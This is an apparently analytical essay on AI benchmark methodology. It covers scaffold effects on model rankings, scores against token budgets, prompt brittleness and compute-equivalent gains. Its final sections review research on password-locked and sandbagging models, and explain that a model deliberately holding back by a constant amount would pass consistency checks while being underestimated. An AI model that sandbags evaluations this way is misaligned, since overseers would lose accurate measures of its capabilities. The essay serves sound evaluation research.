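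| Data | Spread between models (SD, log-odds) | Spread of pair terms (SD, log-odds) | Highest possible reliability with one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Bulut) | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Bulut) | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Nine benchmarks (Hardy and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The pair terms in the nine-benchmark data are somewhat larger than Bulut's, and the models are closer together. Both differences lower the reliability. The spread between models depends on which models are compared. If the pair terms on SWE-bench Verified stayed the same but the models were half as spread out, the reliability would fall from 0.85 to 0.59. A leaderboard that mixes models from several years can therefore be reliable overall without reliably ranking this year's best models.

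This also explains an apparently contrary finding in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), that the order of models stayed approximately the same across eight benchmarks when the scaffold changed. Starace describes that dataset as covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, so many pairs of models probably had very different scores. Ndzomga argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard benchmark, and that few scaffolds are built around one family of models, so their effects average out. These are good reasons to expect the broad order to hold, but they do not apply to two models with similar scores.

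Percentages of variance can also mislead because they depend on what the total includes. In a version of the joint fit that Hardy and colleagues repeated many times, the two kinds of pair term made up only about 2% of the variance in single task results. Differences between models made up 3%, or 5% counting models' strengths on particular benchmarks. Most of the rest came from differences in difficulty between tasks and benchmarks, which affect all models alike, and from chance, whose effect shrinks as more tasks are included. The pair terms are nearly half as large as the differences between models that a ranking is meant to reflect.

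### How large a gap survives

We can estimate how often two models will change places. When A and B move from scaffold R to scaffold S, the common scaffold effects cancel, and the gap between them changes by

change in gap = (A's pair term in S − B's pair term in S) − (A's pair term in R − B's pair term in R)

If the four pair terms are independent with standard deviation s, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 2s. The order of the models reverses when this change is larger than the original gap and in the opposite direction. The table converts log-odds to points at about 10 points per unit, the rate for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified. It leaves out chance variation between runs and applies when we know only the two models' gap in R.

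| Gap in the first scaffold | Chance of reversal, s = 0.31 | Chance of reversal, s = 0.54 | Chance of reversal, s = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| 5 points | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| 10 points | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| 20 points | Under 1% | 3% | 6% |

The gap must be about 3.3 times s for a 95% chance that the order holds, which is 10 points with the smallest of these estimates and about 22 with the largest. Even the first and thirtieth entries on SWE-bench Verified are only 8.8 points apart, so we can't confidently tell from their order which model is better.

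As a rough check, we used the grid of Yao and colleagues, which without Qwen3.8-27B contains 36 pairs of models, each compared in seven scaffolds. We took each pair's gap in one scaffold and checked whether the order was the same in each of the other six. The order reversed 43% of the time when the gap was under 2 points, 35% when it was 2 to 5 points, and 5% when it was 5 points or more. It never reversed when the gap was 10 points or more. Each score comes from one run per task, so some of the smaller reversals are probably due to chance.

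GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first in six of the seven scaffolds and second in the other. Behind it, seven models have averages within 2 points of each other, and their order changes from scaffold to scaffold. GLM-5.3-Flash ranks first of all ten models in Nanobot but eighth in Codex, and Kimi-K3 ranks third in OpenCode but ninth in Claude Code.

Qwen3.8-27B's very low score in Goose also changes the order of models. It trails Kimi-K3 by 41 points in Goose but leads it by nearly 2 in Claude Code. In Goose, Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that the scaffold did not provide, while other models read text files through the command line. The table of reversal chances cannot account for a mismatch like this, so it is not reliable for a model that nobody has tried in the new scaffold.

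The scoring rule can also change the order of models. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first when unfinished work earns partial credit. When only perfect answers count, Sol drops to ninth of ten, solving 23% of tasks, and Qwen comes first with 29%. In the Hermes scaffold, Sol comes first under both rules. Evaluators should check that two scores use the same scoring rule before attributing a reversal to the scaffold.

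### Designs that separate models from scaffolds

The most useful design is a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Each model's average then includes every scaffold once, so the common scaffold effects cancel when models are compared, and the pair terms partly average out. The table shows the results of putting the variances from the joint fit by Hardy and colleagues into their formula, assuming an evaluator can do 100 runs per model.

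| Design | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 tasks in 1 scaffold | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks in each of 4 scaffolds | 100 | 0.84 |
| 100 tasks in each of 4 scaffolds | 400 | 0.88 |

Spreading the same 100 runs over four scaffolds helps far more than running ten times as many tasks in a single scaffold. The figures assume the four scaffolds are typical of those the evaluator cares about. Four lightly edited copies of one scaffold would add little, because they would share most of their pair terms.

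Extra tasks help to separate two systems, but it can take a great many. The top ten SWE-bench Verified entries all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish any of them. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours at the top of the ranking would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. Even then, the result would show only which system is better, not which model, because each system would use the same model and scaffold on every task.

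Evaluators can offset the cost of testing extra scaffolds by running fewer tasks. When Hardy and colleagues kept only 15 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks, the ranking of models had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated 82% lower cost.

Evaluators also need repeated runs to separate pair terms from random variation between runs. Suppose scores depart from the additive prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points, and repeated runs of the same combination vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Subtracting the variance between runs from the total variance leaves 9 − 4 = 5, so the pair terms have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Without repeated runs, the evaluator would overestimate it as 3 points.

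Repeated runs are informative only if the setup stays the same. The evaluator has to fix the scaffold version, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts, and record them with the score. If EPAM's three submissions had included that information, readers could tell whether the 116-task spread between them came from changes to the agent or from luck.

Someone who only wants to choose a system can run each candidate model in the scaffold they plan to use and compare the results, without needing a crossed design.

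## How scores rise with elicitation effort, and whether they level off

A laboratory can double a probe's concentration and measure how the IC50 changes. Most parts of elicitation have no comparable measure. An evaluator can add a tool or rewrite a prompt, but has no unit for how much stronger the elicitation has become. The best candidate is the token budget, the total number of tokens a model may use on a task, which evaluators can count and vary over a huge range. If scores rise with the budget in a regular way, an evaluator could test a model at several budgets and calculate the score it is approaching, much as a laboratory can run an assay at several probe concentrations and extrapolate to Ki.

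### Scores at budgets of up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The tasks came from TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They also reused the Institute's earlier runs of a partly different set of ten models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The first has 71 hacking puzzles and a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and has a cap of 100 million tokens.

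When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, each model had ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that the scaffold had saved the answer. A separate model stopped a run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

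For each number of tokens, the study's curve shows the share of runs that have submitted a correct answer by that point, with partial credit on HealthBench and The Last Ones. The curve cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It therefore shows what a model could achieve if something else picked its best answer. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

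The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the largest one in the study. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
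| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was small because its budget rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, its scores were rising faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores hardly changed, although the budget rose more than 600-fold. The two largest gains are uncertain, with reported spreads of 10 to 11 points around the averages, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

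To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

They counted a curve as still rising if this slope was at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. This test is so sensitive that, with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to pass it, and one is enough on FrontierMath.

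By this standard, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking puzzles and three of five on The Last Ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed, and every model levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget.

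Extra tokens can still be useful when the curve is flat. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer. The other 8% ran out of tokens, so a higher cap could have changed only their results. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have used the tokens better.

The same number of tokens can also produce very different scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run with the full 5 million tokens solved 42% of the tasks on average, while ten separate runs sharing those tokens solved 61% when any one success counted. Splitting the tokens this way added only 3 points on FrontierMath. Further attempts within a run on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. A token budget can therefore act like a concentration only if the evaluator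 also fixes how runs share the tokens and what feedback the model gets.

### A shift that grows with ability

McFadyen and colleagues warn that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate frontier capability as models advance. On the hacking puzzles, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.6, meaning the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs. With six models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model gained more in only 8 of 15 pairs, and SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench showed no clear trend.

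These slopes are in percentage points, so the same shift in log-odds for every model could explain some of the apparent advantage of newer models. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a model at 5% by 7.5 points and one at 40% by 24 points. The different plateaus on FrontierMath are harder to explain this way, though they are based on 12 tasks.

If the shift grows with ability, a correction averaged over older models will underestimate a newer model's score. Suppose that moving from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the log-odds of three successive generations of models, and 0.8 to the fourth. If a fourth-generation model scores 50% at 1 million tokens, the older models' average shift of 0.4 predicts a score of 60% at 10 million, but the true score is 69%. Testing more models from the same three generations would estimate their average shift more precisely, but would not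 correct this error.

The correction factor for a competitive compound, 1 + [L]/Kd, cannot cause this problem because it does not depend on the compound. An evaluator could instead fit the trend across generations and predict a shift of 0.8 for the new model, but this assumes the trend holds for the one model whose response is unknown. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets.

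### Extrapolating to a plateau

If a curve is still rising at the cap, an evaluator might try to calculate where it will end. A simple assumption is that each doubling of the budget adds a fixed fraction, r, of what the previous doubling added. The gains then shrink towards zero and the score approaches

limit = last score + last gain × r / (1 − r)

The table shows two imaginary models that both score 40% with 1 million tokens. The first doubling adds 6 points for model A and 5.4 for model B. After that, r is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B.

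| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 million | 46.0% | 45.4% |
| 4 million | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| 8 million | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 128 million | 63.7% | 68.2% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 94% |

Up to 8 million tokens, the two curves never differ by more than 0.6 points. With 500 runs, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the evaluator could not tell which curve a model was on. The curves' limits are 24 points apart, but even at 16 times the largest tested budget, the scores would differ by only 4.5 points.

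Real data can be just as ambiguous. In 2025, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath. The share of problems solved at least once was 27% with one run and rose to 34%, 40%, 45% and 49% with 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs, gains of 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Epoch AI noted that each gain was about 1 point smaller than the last and estimated that further doublings might add another 6 points, for a limit of about 55%.

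But the same four gains fit a constant ratio equally well, with each gain about 83% of the one before. Both rules match all four gains to within 0.2 points. With a constant ratio, the formula above gives another 20 points, for a limit of about 69%.

A fitted ceiling is usually harder to bound from above than from below, because a model's existing results rule out any ceiling below them but give much less information about how high the ceiling might be. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found this when fitting ceilings to the performance of small models as their training continued, though it was studying training compute, not elicitation. The data fixed the lower bound of each ceiling well but left the upper bound poorly determined for the two models furthest from levelling off.

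The score at an unlimited budget may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because Model B would need about 27 trillion tokens per run to reach 90%. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded user could achieve would do better to estimate the score at a large but affordable budget.

### Opposite directions

Ki is the value that the IC50 approaches as the probe's concentration falls to zero. Evaluators usually want the opposite limit, the score with full elicitation, especially when checking for dangerous capabilities. The limit at zero elicitation is uninformative because a model allowed no tokens scores zero.

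The pharmacologist's limit is much easier to reach. When the probe's concentration is a tenth of its Kd, the IC50 of a competitive compound is only 10% above its Ki, and this can be calculated in advance. There is no theory for calculating which token budget brings a model within 10% of its best possible score. For a competitive compound in a valid assay, the IC50 is also an upper bound on Ki, whereas a score from a limited budget is normally a lower bound on what the model can do. Converting a score to a reference scaffold only moves it from one set of conditions to another, without reaching either limit.

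Forecasters can avoid choosing a limit by making separate predictions for weak and strong elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a limit of 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where nearly every model had a different scaffold. In both cases, they predicted how highly users would rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, then converted those ratings into benchmark scores.

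Elicitation had a large effect in their data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026 they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. On Cybench they forecast only 55% and 66%, which they attributed to developers' much smaller effort on that benchmark. They warned that both forecasts could be too low because they did not account for models trained to make better use of long reasoning.

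In log-odds, the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.2, and the gap between the low and high SWE-bench forecasts was 1.7. If the gap had stayed at 1.2, the high forecast would have been 80% instead of 87%. The top entry in the leaderboard data that Liu and colleagues later analysed solved 79%, which is closer to the 80% figure. But one comparison is weak evidence, and the date of the data may not match the forecast exactly.

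### Prompt wording

Prompts are harder to put on a scale than token budgets, because a longer prompt is not necessarily stronger and two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured this variation. They used one model to rewrite each benchmark question in several ways and other models to discard any version whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. Each remaining question had at least five wordings.

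A question's accessibility is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and a model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across the benchmark. The model answers some questions correctly under every wording and some under none. The rest are brittle, meaning that the outcome depends on the wording. For the typical model, brittle questions made up 55% of TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), 37% of MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and about 20% of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). These figures are probably too low, because testing more wordings can only add to the number of brittle questions.

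Average accessibility doesn't show how successes are distributed across questions. Suppose one model answers every question under half of its wordings, while another answers half the questions under all wordings and the rest under none. Both average 50%. If a user tries five random wordings of each question and needs only one success, the first model succeeds on 97% of questions and the second on 50%. If all five must succeed, the figures are 3% and 50%.

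Real models show milder versions of this. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better when a single success out of five was enough and the other was better when all five had to succeed. Some of the differences were too small to be meaningful, but in 8 pairs both differences were statistically significant and larger than 2 points.

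Random variation in a model's output cannot explain most of this. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-8B's two answers to a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17% of the time when it changed. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

The profiles also show that a change in elicitation can help on some questions and hurt on others. Turning on the thinking mode of six Qwen3 models, which lets them reason at length before answering, lowered their average accuracy on MMLU by only 3 points, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The share answered under every wording fell from 52% to 41%, while the share answered under at least one rose from 86% to 90%. Some of these changes are noise, since repeating a test on GSM8K changed the accessibility of 6% to 12% of questions. Even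 so, adding the same shift to every question's log-odds cannot describe a change that moves so many questions in opposite directions.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to define a countable unit for prompts. Each unit is a short piece of text, such as "no filler words", that repeatedly improves a particular model's results when added to a prompt. They collected units from several sources, searched for the best combination and then estimated how many units they had missed.

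For that estimate they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many units have turned up only once, the search has probably missed others. The formula is

estimated total = units found + f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1))

where f1 is the number of units seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. A search that finds 60 units, 12 of them once and 5 of them twice, gives an estimated total of 71. Spangher and colleagues then fitted a curve to the score as units accumulated and extended it to the estimated total. When they tested the method on units they had already found, its typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predictions eight units ahead.

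The limit from this method applies only to prompts the same search could have produced. Changes in tone or persona do not break down into units, so the method leaves them out. The fitted curves always level off, whatever the data, so they cannot test whether the scores do. Because a unit counts only if it helps a particular model, ten units for one model may be worth three for another.

### Elicitation measured in training compute

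An older proposal measures the benefit of elicitation in terms of training compute, so elicitation doesn't need its own unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how much more training compute a model would need to match the benefit of a tool, prompt or scaffold, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, an evaluator measures the score of a model trained with compute C, adds the enhancement and measures the score again. The evaluator then estimates the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C.

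Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those benchmarks the tools were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. They took the scores from other papers and could often calculate only a lower bound on the equivalent increase.

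The gain has a simple link to the log-odds equation. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds b to a model's log-odds, and an enhancement adds d, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/b)

With b equal to 1, an enhancement that adds 0.7 is worth about five times the compute. The gain is the same for all models only if d and b do not vary between them. Davidson and colleagues noted that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, but they did not measure how the gain changes with size. They also found that gains depend heavily on the task. Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction-following tests but gave no gain on many other benchmarks.

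Later work also found that gains depend on conditions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that training models to reason at length improved performance as much as using about 10 times the compute, with a range from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the gain was four times larger on a mathematics benchmark than on a science one, and larger thinking budgets tended to bring larger gains. Epoch AI considers the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

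Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single multiplier with a function of compute. They studied changes in how developers train models, not enhancements added afterwards, and the models they trained were very small. Most of the changes they tested gave about the same gain at every scale. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew from 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Ho and colleagues write that gains from progress in AI training generally might also vary with compute, but they leave the size of this effect for future work.

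Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements helped less in combination than their separate effects implied. Multiplying the separate effects gives a gain equivalent to 21.7 times the compute, but together the improvements were equivalent to 7.9 times. An evaluator who measured several elicitation techniques one at a time and added their shifts could overestimate the total in the same way.

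Davidson and colleagues suggested using such estimates to set a safety buffer, so that a developer would apply protective measures before a model became dangerously capable, leaving room for later enhancements. If larger models benefit more from an enhancement, a buffer based on tests of smaller models would be too narrow for the largest ones.

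## Reference models whose capability is known

A competition assay works because the laboratory has already measured the probe's Kd. The anchor models in the benchmark equation have no such value, because their scores depend on how evaluators elicited them. A model of known capability would let evaluators check whether a method gives the right answer. The best candidates are models that researchers have trained to hide an ability, and earlier models that have scores on hard tasks.

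### Models with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduces password-locked models and distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to the prompts it receives, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. With an ordinary model, nobody can rule out that a better prompt exists.

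The team trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so that the models' capability was known. The score with the password is the target, and an elicitation method succeeds if it gets close to that score without the password. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and, as a toy exercise, applying simple functions in sequence.

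Fine-tuning on good example answers worked best. On code and mathematics, it brought the models close to the scores they got with the password, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

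When explaining mistakes in code, the fine-tuned models stayed well below their password scores, probably because they could not imitate the example answers well. Fine-tuning on examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced scores above Llama's own but often far below the password score, and adding more examples did not help. This is a problem for testing models that are better than anyone who could write the examples.

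Evaluators who can grade answers but cannot write good ones can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes, but only when the locked model was already right fairly often. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

### Recovery fractions

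A natural way to compare elicitation methods is the share of the hidden performance that each one brings back:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on average. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the same model with its password. Adding random noise to the parameters recovered at most 3%, although some earlier work had found that this method could reveal hidden ability.

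Reference-grafting, the paper's own method, recovered 94% to 101% without retraining. It compares the model's internal activity when the model answers well with its activity when it underperforms, finds the direction in which the two differ, and sets the activity along that direction to its usual value for good answers. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

Recovery was much lower on a harder lock, where extra training had made the hidden ability more difficult to reach. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% and grafting −11%, although the models still performed well with the password.

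*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on locked versions of two Mistral models. The base model had only general training, and the instruct model had also learned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after elicitation, not recovery fractions. Prefilling means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation and trains a small set of added parameters.

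| Method | Base model, plain lock | Base model, harder lock | Instruct model, plain lock | Instruct model, harder lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the reply | 57% | 61% | 50% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% | 51% | 28% |
| Random noise | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 55% | 21% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 58% | 18% | 29% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 57% | 52% | 39% |

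The last row is their own method, which trains small adjustments to a few of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. No method is best in every column. Fine-tuning did better on the harder locks than on the plain ones, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found. The number of examples may explain some of this, since Niyigaba and colleagues discuss fine-tuning with as few as four or sixteen examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between repeats, and fine-tuning all the parameters of the base model with the plain lock gave an average of 28% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

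### How little training it takes

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured recovery in models with no artificial lock, as a share of the gap between a model's scores before and after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic curve, which has the same S shape as a competition curve.

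This gives elicitation a countable unit, which prompts lack, and a maximum that evaluators can measure. But that maximum is the score after full fine-tuning, which may partly reflect abilities the model learned during the fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* offers a way to tell these from abilities the model already had. It found that a few bits of information from a single example can unlock much of an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes orders of magnitude more. Scores alone may not separate the two cases, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out.

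### Using recovery as a calibration factor

If an elicitation method always recovered the same share of hidden performance, evaluators could measure that share on a locked model and use it to correct a new one:

estimated full score = score before elicitation + gain / recovery

Suppose a locked model scores 30% without its password and 80% with it, and fine-tuning raises the locked score to 70%. Fine-tuning has therefore recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, a fraction of 0.8. A new model scores 35% before the same fine-tuning and 59% after it, a gain of 24 points. Dividing 24 by 0.8 gives an estimated gap of 30 points and an estimated full score of 65%. The same calculation in log-odds gives 66%.

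If the new model's full score really is 65% but fine-tuning recovers only 19% of its gap, its score rises from 35% to 41%. The same formula then gives an estimate of 42%, which is 23 points too low. If fine-tuning has no effect, the formula returns the original 35%, however much higher the full score is.

The correction is safest when recovery is close to 1, because it then changes the estimate little. Pharmacologists keep the probe's concentration low for the same reason. A method that recovers nearly all the capability hidden by many different locks is more useful than one with a low but precisely measured recovery, because dividing by a small fraction magnifies any error in the gain.

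The factor would also cover only part of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their models to test whether a method elicits abilities that a prompt could elicit, and they note that tools and further training can add to what a model can do. A recovery fraction for fine-tuning therefore can't be used to estimate a scaffold's effect.

### Why the factor may not carry over

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models told to answer incorrectly. Adding five correct examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU by 46 points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. A factor calculated from Qwen would therefore be useless for Mistral.

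Le and colleagues tested transfer more directly and found that the source of the underperformance mattered much more than the subject of the questions. A direction found with one set of questions worked almost as well on other subjects when the lock was the same. Recovery fell to between 48% and 76% when the direction came from a separately trained lock of the same type. A direction from a model that was underperforming because of a prompt recovered almost none of the performance hidden by a trained lock.

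The measured recovery also depends on the scoring rule. On one published model with the harder lock, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the team looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when the team counted only coherent answers.

Natural under-elicitation may differ even more from an artificial lock. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons:

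- A password lock can be a simple rule inside the model, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways.
- Their locked models still attempted the tasks, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reward. A real model might never show the hidden ability during training.
- On most tasks, the locked model learned to imitate a separate copy of its base model that the team had trained to be good at the task. This may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring back.

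In the toy exercise, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. Most published recovery fractions come from locks added later, so they may be too high.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on one correct example restored full performance in every model made to underperform, but sometimes also raised the scores of normal models. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

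### Earlier models as a yardstick

Earlier models are less artificial references, and evaluators often have years of results for them. Their abilities are known less certainly, because the scores used to estimate them also depend on elicitation. They can still help when a new model solves nearly every task on a benchmark and its score no longer distinguishes it from competing models.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it will do on hard ones. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used those from one half-year as references for those from the next. In each subject, a task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers then tried to predict each model's ability, as measured on the remaining tasks.

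The best method used another AI model as a judge. Given two correct solutions to the same easy task, the judge predicted which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models of known ability showed how the judge's choices related to differences in ability. Comparisons between the references and a new model then placed the new model on the same scale. The judge was given solutions to up to 100 easy tasks per subject.

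For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references, so the typical errors were about 0.5 and 1.2 units. On the log-odds scale of the Rasch model, an error of 0.5 would mean predicting a success rate of 62% when the true rate is 50%.

| Subject | Baseline error | Error with pairwise judging |
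|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The improvement was statistically significant for coding and cybersecurity but not for science or mathematics. The judge also beat the baseline on all six closed models in a separate coding test, although it could not see their reasoning.

However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that models do not improve from one half-year to the next. Using the study's published ability estimates, we can test a baseline that adds the previous half-year's average improvement. For the early-2026 models, this would have cut the squared error from about 0.6 to 0.2, although it would have made the mathematics predictions worse. The estimates cover easy tasks as well as hard ones, so these errors are not directly comparable with the judge's 0.26. Still, the results suggest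 that much of the judge's advantage comes from detecting that newer models are generally better, which evaluators already knew.

The method failed badly on the first models in the study that reasoned at length before answering. These appeared in early 2025, when all the references were older models that did not reason this way. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three new models without lengthy reasoning and 6.20 for five with it. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. An error of 2.5 units would turn a true success rate of 50% into a prediction of 8%. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the squared error only to 3.37.

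Control compounds fail in the same way when a new compound has a different mechanism. More reference models from late 2024 would not have helped if none of them reasoned in the new way.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers use the term sandbagging for deliberate underperformance on a test. It adds a term to the benchmark equation:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold − difficulty − suppression

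Suppression is the amount by which the model holds back. It is zero for a cooperative model, so the scores of cooperative reference models contain no information about it.

Suppose scaffold S adds 0.49 to every model's log-odds compared with the reference scaffold R. A new model could solve 80% of the tasks in S but deliberately solves only 40%, a suppression of 1.79 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.49 gives an estimated score of 29% in R, when the model could achieve 71%. The correction removes the scaffold's effect but none of the suppression. Testing more reference models would make the estimate of 0.49 more precise but would not correct for the suppression.

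Checking whether scores are consistent may not reveal the problem either. If the model holds back by the same amount in every scaffold, the equation fits its scores perfectly but underestimates its ability. If the amount changes from test to test, the scores look like ordinary pair effects. Binding assays don't have this problem, because a compound's affinity does not depend on whether someone is measuring it.

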